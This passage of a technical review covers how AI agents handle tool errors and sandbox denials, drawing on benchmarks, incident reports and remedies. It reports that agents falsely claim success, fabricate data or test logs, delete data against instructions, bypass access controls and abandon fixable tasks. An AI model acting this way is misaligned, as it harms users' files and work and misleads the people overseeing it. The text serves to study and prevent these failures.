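*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on simulated tasks such as booking a flight or closing a support ticket. The benchmark checks whether the final state is right, for example whether the correct passenger has a confirmed booking. In 320 runs that tested fault types separately or mixed, agents completed 98.75% of tasks with timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses and 93.75% with rate limits, where a service refuses requests after receiving too many. Gupta reports that agents abandoned tasks after a rate limit instead of waiting and retrying.

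These differences are very small. Each condition had only 80 runs, with 79 successes in the best and 75 in the worst. The high score with partial responses doesn't contradict RetryRealistic, because an agent can book the right flight and still misreport what it found along the way.

In the main experiment's runs with faults, agents using ReAct, which alternates reasoning and acting, recovered from 38 of 47 faults. Agents using Reflexion, which adds self-criticism after a failure, recovered from 35 of 52 and made more extra calls. This suggests that agents don't learn what went wrong from reflection alone, though the sample is small. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) also notes that the benchmark covers only two models and short tasks.

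*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of an agent stopping early. The benchmark has 47 tasks and more than 300 tools for simulated applications, with occasional random failures. In one task, GPT-5.1 had to like a contact's latest post. It found the post and tried to like it, but the tool returned a message reporting a network issue and instructing it to try again. GPT-5.1 instead told the user that it couldn't complete the action. The correct solution was to call a tool that speeds up the application's network connection, then retry liking the post.

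Li and colleagues call this "strategic defeatism" and say that it was especially common in GPT-5. GPT-5.1 completed 19.14% of the tasks, compared with 55.31% for Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, and 93.61% for human volunteers. GPT-5.1 averaged 2.55 successful tool calls per task and the volunteers averaged 10.11, which is consistent with the agent stopping early. However, the completion rates reflect every kind of failure, so they don't show how many tasks GPT-5.1 lost by giving up after an error.

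By RetryRealistic's standards, GPT-5.1 failed but reported its failure honestly. Stopping with a clear report may be what the user wants after a sandbox denial, but it is the wrong response to a temporary network fault, and many sandbox errors look like one. An agent that gives up on every error will abandon tasks it could finish, while constant retrying will waste time on requests the sandbox will always refuse.

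### Results for stronger models

None of the four agents in RetryRealistic was among the strongest models of late 2026, and ReliabilityBench used models that were already old when it came out. Other 2026 benchmarks include stronger models, but they measure how agents respond to errors less directly.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and tested the effect of injected connection faults. Each model attempted each task three times. With the faults, the share of tasks a model completed at least once stayed about the same, but the share it completed all three times fell by up to 24 percentage points. These faults were temporary, so the result applies more to flaky connections than to sandbox rules.

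*EmailBench* (2026) recorded what agents did immediately after a failed call in email and office tasks. The table shows its percentages converted into counts. Two of the configurations have an R in their benchmark labels.

| Model | Failed calls | No further call | Next call used the same tool | Next call succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30 | 16 | 14 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29 | 11 | 12 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
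| GPT-5.4 | 25 | 8 | 16 of 17 | 1 of 17 |
| GPT-5.4-R | 24 | 7 | 8 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| GPT-5.5-R | 106 | 8 | 85 of 98 | 14 of 98 |

GPT-5 made no further call after more than half of its failures, much like GPT-5.1 in ComplexMCP. GPT-5.5-R nearly always continued, usually with the same tool, and usually failed again. The newer model was more persistent, but not obviously better at choosing what to try next. The numbers are small. A successful next call also doesn't mean the agent completed the task, since the agent may have done something unrelated.

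*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports a more favourable result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the business platform ServiceNow. Nearly all of the agent's tool calls were `curl` commands, and the errors occurred naturally rather than being injected. Tool error rates were similar in successful and failed tasks, so the agent generally recovered from individual errors. It usually failed because it made too little progress on the task itself, and occasionally because it got stuck in a long unproductive loop.

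This is a useful check on the injected-fault experiments because ordinary errors are often easy to fix. For example, a command with a wrong parameter works once the agent corrects it. A sandbox denial can't be fixed that way, so Sonnet 4.6's result is probably too optimistic for denials. The results for RetryRealistic's weaker models may likewise be too pessimistic.

### Tasks that change something

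RetryRealistic grades the answer an agent states and doesn't accept a reply that only says the results are in a file. It barely tests whether an agent claims to have made a change that it didn't make. That is the most relevant question for a sandbox, because a coding agent's main job is to change files and many sandbox denials block writes.

Kraishan's tasks do change the state of a simulated service, but the damage from a fault is hard to measure because runs vary even without one. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. With a timeout, a renamed parameter or a wrong value, the figure was about 60%, within normal variation. Only the permanent loss of a tool clearly reduced it, to 39.9%. A sandbox that blocks the only route to a file or host is more like a lost tool than a timeout.

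Benchmarks that compare an agent's final claim with the actual outcome find many false reports of success. In *AutomationBench* (2026), which covers business tasks such as updating customer records, Opus claimed success in 72% of its failures, GPT 5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. Common causes of these failures were searching in the wrong place and processing only some of the items on a list, so most of them probably didn't involve a broken tool.

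*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined this problem in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps where the database shows what the agent changed. Among agents that explicitly signalled completion, 75.8% of failures were false claims of success. Some agents read data without changing anything, then reported that the job was done. Easier tasks produced more false claims because agents stopped after very little work. A denied write leaves the same mismatch between the agent's report and what is on disk. If the denial produces a visible error, the other experiments suggest that most agents will notice it. If the write appears to succeed and then disappears, the agent will notice only if it checks somewhere the loss is visible.

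## How does one unnoticed failure grow into lost files or a false report?

An agent that misses a failure plans its next steps as if the failed step had worked. Suppose it writes "the folder is ready" after a command that didn't create the folder. That sentence becomes part of the text the agent works from, so later commands may damage files by relying on the missing folder, and the final summary may describe work that never happened.

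### The Gemini CLI incident

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, in a folder he had set up for experiments. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, quoting Mashable, describes him as a product lead at the security company Cyware who says he is not a developer. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the loss of his files to 21 July.

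Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the files in it to `anuraag_xyz project`. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) and a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage give roughly this sequence:

1. The agent found that it couldn't rename the folder it was in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
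2. It ran `mkdir` to create `anuraag_xyz project` in the folder above, and took the command as successful.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where `*` matches the files in the current folder and `..` means the folder above.
4. It found subfolders still in the project folder and tried to move them separately.
5. Gupta looked for the new folder on his desktop and couldn't find it. He asked the agent to undo the changes, but it couldn't find the files either and told him that it had lost his data.

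According to Gupta, each moved file overwrote the one before, so only the last file survived. He also pointed out that the agent never did a read-after-write check, which here would have meant listing the new folder to confirm that it existed.

The evidence for this account is thin. The claim that `mkdir` failed comes partly from a guess by the agent, which told Gupta afterwards that the command had "likely failed silently". Gupta wrote his technical explanation with the help of AI, said he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line, and asked experts to correct him. Google had not responded when Mashable published its report.

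### Three files and a missing folder

Suppose the project folder holds `app.py`, `data.csv` and `notes.txt`, and the agent tries to move them to `..\archive`, a folder that doesn't exist. According to Gupta's explanation, Windows would treat `archive` as a new name for each file.

| Step | What is on the disk afterwards | Lost so far |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir` fails | All three files, in place | Nothing |
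| Move `app.py` | `app.py` is now a file called `archive` | Nothing |
| Move `data.csv` | `archive` now holds the contents of `data.csv` | `app.py` |
| Move `notes.txt` | `archive` now holds the contents of `notes.txt` | `app.py` and `data.csv` |

If the agent checks right after `mkdir`, it only has to create the folder again. After the first move, it can still undo the mistake by renaming the file. From the second move on, it could still find the damage by checking, but it would need a backup to repair it.

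Gupta cited Microsoft's page on the Command Prompt's `move` for this behaviour, but several people in the Hacker News discussion could not find it there. The page doesn't explain what happens when the destination folder is missing. It does say that `move` asks before overwriting a file, unless it runs from a batch script or someone has turned confirmation off. The *move* page in tldr, a community reference for commands, supports part of Gupta's explanation. It says that `move` renames a file when the target isn't an existing directory.

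PowerShell, the newer Windows shell, has a different command with the same name. According to Microsoft's *Move-Item*, if the destination folder is missing, the first item becomes a file with the folder's name. PowerShell then reports that the file already exists instead of overwriting it.

Gupta's record of the session came from PowerShell, but the agent more likely ran the Command Prompt's `move`. Gemini CLI's *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)*, in a copy from early July 2025, describes the agent's commands on Windows as running in the Command Prompt through `cmd.exe /c`. A later version of the page, *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)*, describes PowerShell instead, so anyone who repeats the test with a current version of Gemini CLI may get a different result.

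The next table applies each behaviour to the three example files.

| How the agent moves the files | Expected result when the folder is missing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Command Prompt, one file at a time, with the overwrite question on | Renames `app.py`, then asks before replacing it | Microsoft and tldr |
| Command Prompt, one file at a time, from a batch script | Each file replaces the one before, without asking | Microsoft and tldr |
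| Command Prompt, all files at once with `*` | Refuses, and all three files stay | A Hacker News commenter |
| PowerShell | Renames `app.py`, then gives an error; the other two files stay | Microsoft |

Files are silently overwritten only if they are moved separately and without an overwrite prompt, but the agent reportedly used a single `move *`. The commenter said that this command stops with the message `Cannot move multiple files to a single file`. That error would have protected Gupta's files, so it can't fully explain what happened either. Other commenters inferred from the session that the files had left the project folder, since only subfolders remained there after the move.

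Another problem with Gupta's explanation is that if each file had replaced the one before, the last one should have been in the folder above, under the name `anuraag_xyz project`. A commenter on frontpage's copy of the discussion could not find it in the command output. Someone else claimed that `move *` creates a missing folder, but then all the files should have been inside it. These forum claims are unverified and none accounts for everything Gupta reported, so how the files disappeared is still unknown.

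A backslash after the folder's name, as in `..\archive\`, might have prevented the loss. With the backslash, Windows requires the target to be a folder. One commenter showed that if the folder is missing, the Command Prompt reports that it can't find the path and moves nothing.

### Did the workspace boundary play a part?

Nobody has established whether `mkdir` failed or, if it did, why. One commenter suggested that the sandbox had blocked it because the new folder was meant to go in the project's parent folder, outside the workspace. Most of the sandboxes described earlier would block that write by default.

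But a sandbox that refused to create a folder there should also have refused to move files there, and a refused move normally leaves the files where they are. A denial could therefore explain the missing folder, but not the missing files, unless the limit applied only to creating the folder. It's also unclear whether Gupta had an enforced sandbox at all. Another commenter asked why he hadn't used Gemini CLI's `--sandbox` option, which suggests that users had to turn it on.

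The boundary seems to have mattered more once the files were gone. The agent told Gupta that security constraints "prevent me from searching outside the project directory". If that was true, it had tried to move the files to a place it couldn't inspect, so it couldn't check the result itself. Before moving anything, it could have asked Gupta to confirm that the folder existed. But the statement may have been wrong, since a commenter noted that the agent kept repeating this limit while some of its actions seemed to go beyond it.

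### How unnoticed errors add up

The risk of an unnoticed error can be small at each step and still be large for a whole task. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of an error that the agent misses, and the steps are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another. The chance of getting through one step without such an error is 0.98, so for 30 steps it is

0.98 × 0.98 × … × 0.98 = 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55.

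About 55% of runs have no unnoticed errors. The table gives this share for other run lengths and error rates. The error rates are examples, not measurements of any agent.

| Steps in the run | 1% per step | 2% per step | 5% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| 30 | 74% | 55% | 21% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 0.6% |

If the agent checks its work after each step and catches nine out of ten of the errors it would otherwise have missed, the chance of an unnoticed error falls from 2% to 0.2% per step, and 94% of 30-step runs have no unnoticed errors.

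Checking only the writes helps less. If 10 of the 30 steps are writes and the agent checks those in the same way, the share of clean runs rises only from 55% to 65%, because the other 20 steps remain unchecked. Those steps include searches and file reads, and the RetryRealistic experiment found that agents often accept incomplete data from them. Checking writes can still be worthwhile, because a bad write can destroy something, while a bad read usually leads to a wrong answer.

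Real steps aren't independent, partly because errors often share a cause. If a sandbox hides a developer's Git hooks, every commit in that project skips them. Suppose one run in ten is in a badly configured project where each step has a 20% chance of an unnoticed error, and the other nine have no risk at all. The average is still 2% per step, but about 90% of runs are now clean instead of 55%, and the rest have six errors each on average. A user with a good setup may see no problem for months, while another user of the same product has one in almost every session.

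One error can also make the next more likely. In the example with three files, each move would have been correct if the folder had existed. Because the folder is missing, one missed failure is enough for the agent to lose `app.py` and then `data.csv`.

Sometimes a later step exposes the mistake. If the agent had next tried to enter the missing folder, Windows would have reported an error, and the agent could have gone back and created the folder. The simple calculation counts that run as a failure because it contains an unnoticed error, but the task could still end well. The outcome depends largely on whether the agent runs a command that fails visibly before it runs one that destroys something.

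### What users reported in 547 incidents

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected GitHub reports of harmful failures from people using coding tools for ordinary work. They started with 19 systems and excluded six agent frameworks, whose reports mostly concerned interface bugs, local environment errors and other problems unrelated to the model. The other 13 repositories, including Claude Code's, contained 16,586 issues.

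Three language models voted on which issues might describe a safety failure, which left 789 issues. The first author and two annotators then read these and kept 547, removing setup errors, feature requests and bugs with no practical effect on the user's work.

The first author developed categories for the incidents from earlier research and 118 of the GitHub issues. Two annotators learned the categories by working through 100 issues together, then coded 30 and 39 issues on their own as a test. Their agreement with the first author was 0.93 and 1.00 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. An incident could have several labels, so the counts below overlap.

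| Label | What it covers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint or instruction violation | The agent ignores an explicit instruction | 221 |
| Destructive operation | The agent permanently deletes data, code or system files without permission | 134 |
| Authorisation bypass | The agent gets around access controls | 100 |
| Deception | The agent claims to have done or investigated something without evidence that it did | 86 |
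| Fabrication | The agent also forges evidence, such as a test log | 53 |
| False assurance | The agent confidently presents a flawed or untested solution | 50 |

"Fabrication" has a narrower meaning here than in the previous section's experiments, where stating a wrong value counted as fabrication. "Deception" describes what the agent wrote, and Al Hasan and Biswas make no claim about the agent's intent.

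More than 65% of the incidents happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration. Both kinds of work change the state of a project or a machine, so a mistake can remain after the conversation ends. When agents couldn't complete such tasks, they often changed the environment, suppressed errors or claimed success without evidence, instead of stopping. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 incidents high or critical in severity, and counted data loss in 170.

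One report from September 2025 shows how a false statement can prolong a failure. A user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live service on Cloudflare, a hosting platform, and told it not to change existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the service failed to start. When the user objected, the agent claimed to have restored the file and said a comparison with the original showed no differences, but its changes were still there. The agent had also added a library without checking that it worked on Cloudflare, and the library caused a separate crash. The user spent hours on repairs and had to return to an earlier version.

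Another incident is closer to the silent write failures described earlier. An agent's own file-writing tool damaged text by dropping part of the encoding of certain characters, as can happen to accented letters. With this kind of fault, the file on disk is wrong even if the agent chose the right text and the right file, and the agent would have to read the file back to find out.

A failure can also grow without any further action by the agent. A developer asked Claude Code to set up a database on Microsoft's Azure cloud for a small set of development data. The agent chose one that cost $375 a month and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

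### Why the counts give no failure rate

The 547 incidents can't give a failure rate because Al Hasan and Biswas counted reports and don't have the total number of tasks. The rate would be about 0.05% if the incidents came from a million tasks, and a tenth of that if they came from ten million. Dividing 547 by the 16,586 issues gives 3.3%, but that is a share of GitHub issues, not of agent tasks.

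People are also more likely to report a failure that destroyed weeks of work than one that wasted five minutes, which probably raises the share of severe incidents in the reports. Silent failures could be much more common than the reports suggest, because people can't report a failure they haven't noticed.

The share of incidents that occurred during bug fixing has the same limitation. It may be high because bug fixing is risky, or because developers often use agents for it. To compare the risk of different tasks, researchers would need to know how many times agents attempted each one.

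### Which incidents did a sandbox cause?

The study has no label for failures that start with a sandbox denial, and its selection criteria probably excluded many of them. For example, a user who writes that `uv` can't save its cache is describing a local environment error or a setup problem, and the study excluded both. The closest label, "false refusal" (12 incidents), covers agents that wrongly treat a safe request as forbidden, not operating systems that block a write.

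The 100 authorisation bypasses don't fill this gap. A blocked agent sometimes tries another route instead of stopping, but the label alone doesn't show whether an agent had been blocked first.

The table sorts several incidents by how they began. In one, which press reports often mention together with Gupta's, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, in July 2025.

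| Incident | First failure | Did a sandbox cause it? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped Git hooks | Git couldn't see the shared hook directory | Yes | Checks failed on the server |
| Gemini CLI | `mkdir` reportedly created no folder | Unknown | Gupta couldn't find the folder |
| Replit | The agent reportedly ran destructive commands during a code freeze | Nothing suggests it | Lemkin found the database gone |
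| Cloudflare service | The agent changed a file against instructions | Nothing suggests it | The service failed to start |
| Azure database | The agent chose an expensive option | Nothing suggests it | The bill arrived |

The Replit and Cloudflare agents did damage because they could change things their users had told them to leave alone. Tighter access limits might have prevented both incidents, but they make the Git problem worse. Lemkin eventually recovered his data, according to WinBuzzer.

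The reports often lack the details needed to sort more of the 547 incidents this way. To identify a sandbox denial, a reader needs at least the failed command, its output and the limits in force at the time. Al Hasan and Biswas note that public issues frequently leave out even the user's prompt.

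## What makes a failure easier for an agent to notice and recover from?

A useful denial message includes which operation failed, which rule blocked it, whether a retry can succeed, and what the agent may do next. Most of the errors in earlier sections include only the failed operation, and some identify it incorrectly.

The table shows what the harness could add when an agent runs `uv python install 3.13` in Magpie's setup on Linux and gets `Read-only file system`.

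| Part | What the agent gets now | What it could get |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | A write failed | uv could not write to `~/.local/share/uv/` |
| Rule | Nothing | The sandbox keeps this directory read-only because programs outside the sandbox run files from it |
| Retry | Nothing | A retry will fail until the user changes the rule |
| Next step | Nothing | Ask the user to run `uv python install 3.13` in a terminal; do not install Python in another directory |

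The last part also rules out the unsafe workaround described earlier.

uv can't print this message itself because it doesn't know the sandbox's rules. The harness does, since it set up the sandbox, but it has to work out from the command's output which rule was responsible, and it may guess wrong.

### The next step matters most

In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested how the wording of error messages affects five OpenAI models. They replayed tasks from a standard tool-calling benchmark up to a chosen call, made that call fail, and continued from the same saved state with different error messages. The agents could only call the task's own tools and had no terminal. The table gives the average share of tasks they completed.

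| Failure | Text after the cause | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Expired login | Nothing | 82% |
| Expired login | A terminal command the agent can't run | 45% |
| Expired login | The name of the login tool | 84% |
| Rate limit | Nothing | 5% |
| Rate limit | "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| Rate limit | Wait a few seconds, then call the named tool again | 88% |
| Missing permission | Nothing | 0% |
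| Missing permission | "Please re-authorize to continue." | 28% |
| Missing permission | The name of the login tool | 53% |

Adding the terminal command reduced recovery most for GPT-6 Astra, which recovered in 75% of runs when given only the cause and in 6% when also given the command. It had the login tool and the credentials, but usually left the repair to the user. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models follow written instructions more strictly. All five models come from one company, so other companies' models may behave differently.

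A more informative error message doesn't always help agents recover. When a call hit a rate limit, agents recovered 59% of the time if the message said only "Operation failed.", but 5% of the time if it named the limit, because they stopped instead of retrying. The test exaggerates the benefit of retrying, since the repeated call always worked immediately, which isn't guaranteed with a real rate limit.

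When the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as a missing field, the wording of the error message hardly mattered because the agent could see what to correct. The agent can't see a sandbox rule in its call, so wording should matter more for sandbox denials. Like the terminal command, an instruction to edit a protected settings file will probably lead the agent to stop. Stopping is fine if only the user can change the rule. If the agent has an approved way to request access, as in Codex and Zed, the denial message should include it.

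*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) found something similar for silent failures. Its monitor checks tool results against expected properties and can catch, for example, a negative price. It then adds a note that names the violated property and lists tools that could help. On ToolMaze, a benchmark that breaks tools during a task, the notes raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. The gain disappeared without the list of tools, while the amount of diagnostic detail made no detectable difference. A denial should still include the rule, because the user needs it to change the right setting.

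### Where the model reads the message

The position of the message can matter as much as its wording. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorted errors into temporary, fixable, permanent and ambiguous. For the first three, it added one sentence of guidance telling the agent to repeat the call, correct it, or stop and tell the user, respectively.

Llama-3.1-8B kept calling a tool after permanent errors when researchers deleted the failed call from the conversation and added a note about it to the end of the user's earlier message. It did so in all 60 cases even when told "Do not call any tool again." When the failed call stayed in the conversation and a new user message followed it, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases, so the researchers chose this arrangement and put the note in the new message.

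They also tried this with Qwen Code, a coding agent, in a situation similar to a sandbox denial. The agent had to fetch data and write it to a file, but the data service refused access. Two models each attempted six tasks.

| | Qwen3-8B, no note | Qwen3-32B, no note | Both, with note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reported the access problem | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Runs that wrote a result file anyway | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 12 |
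| Average requests to the service | 7.7 | 3.8 | 1 |

The agent never received the data, so any result file it wrote had to be invented. The sample is small, but the difference is large and consistent across both models.

The notes raised the pass rate on ToolMaze's visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. But when the fault was permanent, a pass meant only that the agent stopped, not that it finished the task. The notes made no measurable difference on Kraishan's benchmark, which includes silent errors.

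Woo and colleagues' software identifies errors by their wording. On ToolMaze, it gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of visible errors, wrong guidance for 3.9%, and none for the rest. A comparison program that had access to the type of every fault did 17 to 19 points better.

Sandbox errors would be particularly hard for the software to classify because their wording is often misleading. Its rules class `EAI_AGAIN`, a common error code for a failed name lookup, as temporary. A sandbox that cuts off the network can cause the same error, and the agent would then read that a retry should succeed. The rules class read-only errors as permanent, although an agent that gets one because it lost its `TMPDIR` setting only needs to set it again. To give the right advice in both cases, the software would need access to the sandbox's rules.

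### What Cursor changed

After watching its agents fail, Cursor first added the sandbox's limits to the description of the shell tool, according to *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026). The description explained whether commands had file, Git or network access and how the agent could request more.

After that change, agents on Cursor's internal benchmark still often reran the same blocked command without requesting different permissions. Cursor then also changed the command results to show which sandbox limit caused a failure and, in some cases, recommend that the agent request more access.

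Haugland reports that agents then recovered "far more gracefully" and that benchmark performance "improved significantly", but gives no figures, so the account is weak evidence for the size of the improvement. It is good evidence that describing the limits in advance did not stop the retries. It doesn't cover how often the new messages wrongly identify the sandbox as the cause of a failure or recommend access that the agent doesn't need.

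The change also can't have covered every case. In the Git worktrees report described earlier, which came a month later, the agent still saw a blocked file as an empty one owned by root.

### Magpie's hints and probes

Magpie can't rewrite Claude Code's own messages, so it adds hints beside them. After every shell command, a hook searches the output for known error strings. If it finds one, it prints a line that starts with `[sandbox-hint]` and points to the matching entry in Magpie's catalogue. Apache Magpie's *tools/agent-isolation/* lists four groups of errors:

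- an SSH key agent or hardware key that the command can't reach
- a test that can't open a local port
- a blocked Docker or Podman socket
- a temporary file that the command can't create in `/tmp`

The catalogue describes another hint for failed writes to uv's directory. If the hook receives data in an unexpected format, it prints nothing. This keeps a broken hook from disrupting the agent, but a change in Claude Code's output could turn off all the hints without anyone noticing.

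Text matching also causes false alarms. Clash, another tool that adds such hints, searches for `operation not permitted` and `permission denied`. According to a comment in its source code, the second phrase is also common in ordinary file errors. If a script lacks execute permission, for example, a hint about the sandbox could lead the agent to ask for access when it only needs to run `chmod`.

Some failures, such as the skipped Git hooks, produce no text to match. For these, Magpie's diagnostic, called the doctor, tests for each known problem directly. From inside the sandbox, it checks whether commands can see the shared hook directory, run uv and prek, open a local port and reach the container gateway. It always runs every check, even when the user suspects only one problem.

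The doctor runs under the same limits as the agent, so its results can be misleading. In one configuration, it can't read the gateway's files and so can't get the gateway's status, even though the gateway may be running normally. Someone also has to think to run the doctor, which is unlikely when a commit appears to have succeeded. Magpie's setup check also covers the hook directory, so a user who runs it after installation can find the problem before the first commit.

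Magpie instructs agents that they may change a request the container gateway refuses, but may not go around the refusal. For example, an agent that asked to mount a forbidden folder may ask for an allowed one instead. If no change to the request could work, the agent must stop and report. Magpie does not enforce this instruction and gives no figures on how often agents follow it. Woo and colleagues' 12 runs suggest that such an instruction can work if the agent receives it when its request is refused.

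### A more careful way to write a file

Resilient Write, the tool that Agyemang and colleagues built after the content-filter incident described earlier, gives the agent a replacement for its usual file-writing tool. Before writing, the agent can have its text scored for patterns that a filter might reject, such as access keys. A write then goes as follows:

1. The tool writes the text to a new temporary file and makes the operating system save it to disk.
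2. It reads the temporary file back and computes its SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the text changes.
3. It compares this hash with the hash of the text it received. If they differ, it deletes the temporary file and returns an error.
4. If they match, it renames the temporary file to the final name in a single operation. The final file therefore contains either the old text or the new text, never a mixture.

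The agent can also supply the hash of the version it last read. If the file has changed since then, the tool rejects the write, which protects any edits the user has made.

Every error has one of five types, such as `blocked` or `write_corruption`, along with a likely cause, a suggested action and a retry budget. For the rejected report, the agent would learn that a content filter had matched an access key, that it should remove the key, and that it had two retries left. Each identical retry reduces the budget, and at zero the tool rejects further retries. Agyemang and colleagues write that the server doesn't store the retry budget, but they don't explain how it then recognises an identical retry.

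The hash comparison also doesn't catch every failure. If part of the text is lost before it reaches the tool, the tool computes both hashes from the shortened text and they match. A file saved in a virtual machine's home directory also passes, even though the user will never see it on their own disk. And because each file is written separately, a crash halfway through a set of related edits leaves some files new and others old.

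Claude Code runs local MCP servers such as Resilient Write outside its sandbox, so files written through Resilient Write would reach the user's disk. But only the tool's own path checks would limit where the agent can write with it.

### How good is the evidence for Resilient Write?

Agyemang and colleagues report that Resilient Write makes recovery 5 times faster, data loss 50 times less likely and self-correction 13 times more common than with a direct write. The table shows where these multiples come from.

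| Measure | Direct write | Temporary file and rename only | Resilient Write | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | 10 s | 5.5 s | 2 s | Measured during development |
| Wasted calls | 25% | 12.5% | 3% | Measured during development |
| Chance of data loss | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | Estimate informed by a language model |
| Self-correction | 5% | 15% | 65% | Estimate informed by a language model |

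To get the two estimates, Agyemang and colleagues had Gemma 3, a small model running locally, rank how badly each type of failure affects an agent's productivity. The ranking can't measure how often files get lost or agents correct themselves, so it is weak evidence for the 50-fold and 13-fold improvements.

They also replayed the original incident with the tool in place. The scoring step rated the draft "high" risk, the agent removed the key prefixes, and it needed two write attempts instead of six. This was a single replay of the problem the tool was built to solve. The "high" rating is slightly puzzling because, by the published formula, access keys alone can contribute at most 0.35 × 1.5 = 0.525, and "high" starts at 0.70. Something else in the draft must have raised the score.

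The 186 automated tests check that the software works as designed, not that agents do better with it. The larger experiment is a benchmark with six scenarios:

- finding errors in a log too large to read at once
- removing a fake key before writing a file
- assembling a report from several pieces
- continuing to read a file that changes partway through
- handing unfinished work to a second agent
- moving a secret key out of source code

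The main part of the benchmark tested 13 models three times on each scenario, for 234 runs in all. GPT-5.5 and three Claude models passed every run, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 17%. All the runs used Resilient Write and its companion for reading files, and choosing the right tools counted for a quarter of the score. The results therefore show which models can use these tools, but not whether the tools work better than ordinary ones.

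In the most relevant scenario, the changing file, the agent gets a specific error that the file has changed and has to resume from its current position. Llama 4 Maverick did this in all three runs, although it failed every other scenario. A precise error may be enough to help a weak model, but confirming this would require a comparison with a vague error.

### RetryRealistic's monitor

The remedies so far aim to improve what the agent receives from a tool. Kaynar and colleagues instead had a second model, the Monitor (Claude Sonnet 4.6), watch the agent in RetryRealistic.

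It starts after the first error. After each further step, it receives the task, the agent's actions so far, and counts of identical retries and consecutive errors. It can then send the agent an instruction, up to five times per run. After a permission denial, for example, it should tell the agent to use another source or report that the data is unavailable.

When the agent submits its final answer, the Monitor applies up to four checks:

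1. **Grounding:** code looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and objects if none of them appears there.
2. **Surface:** if the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to restate its result.
3. **Recompute:** for a sum, average or count, code repeats the calculation with the rows the agent retrieved. This happens before the grounding check can object, because a correct total may not appear in any tool result.
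4. **Drift:** the second model judges whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task.

If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise its answer. Code does most of the checking because an earlier version, which asked the model whether an answer was fabricated, was unreliable. Of that version's 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 were to correct ones.

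With the full Monitor, the share of correct runs rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The two Llama models gained most, with the smaller rising from 19% to 39% correct and the larger from 33% to 55%. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

The Monitor helped much less with partial data, the most dangerous fault. Fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the drift check, it was 40.7%, no better than with no Monitor. One reason is that errors trigger the Monitor, and partial data doesn't produce any. The Monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault.

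The final checks rely on the same incomplete data. In the earlier revenue example, the recompute check would add up the same half of the rows, get the same wrong total and pass.

### Asking the agent to be honest

Kaynar and colleagues also tried a much simpler remedy, a short instruction to report when data is unavailable and never invent a value. The effect varied by fault, but overall, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, and correct answers barely changed, from 45.6% to 44.9%.

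| Fault | Fabricated without the instruction | Fabricated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 15% | 6% |
| Login required | 13% | 7% |
| Network error | 14% | 10% |
| Partial data | 38% | 40% |

Telling an agent to be honest helps when it knows it has no data, but changes nothing when it mistakes half the rows for all of them, because it isn't trying to deceive anyone. The instruction is probably worth adding for sandbox users, since denials are common and adding it takes almost no effort, but it won't help an agent notice a hidden folder.

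### Checking where the user will look

A clear error message can help only if some part of the system detects that an operation failed. Catching a silent failure requires comparing the result with what the user wanted, using information that the failure did not affect.

| Failure | A check that would miss it | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Git skips hidden hooks | The commit's exit code | Listing the hook directory from inside and outside the sandbox |
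| A query returns half the rows | Adding up the same rows again | Asking the database for a row count |
| A file exists only in a virtual machine | Reading it back inside the machine | Looking for it on the user's disk |
| A search misses hidden folders | Repeating the search | Comparing the files searched with Git's list of tracked files |

The row count would probably have worked in RetryRealistic, because a count returns only one row and the partial-data fault could not shorten a one-row result. Kaynar and colleagues did not test this remedy.

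The harness could check whether writes succeeded. Suppose an agent in Docker Sandboxes reports that it has saved `report.md`. A small program on the user's computer looks for the file in the project folder and compares its hash with the hash of the text the agent meant to write. If the agent saved the file in the virtual machine's home directory instead, the program won't find it, and the harness can report this to the agent before the virtual machine is deleted along with the file. In Claude Code, the built-in Read tool could similarly check files written by sandboxed shell commands, since it runs outside the sandbox.

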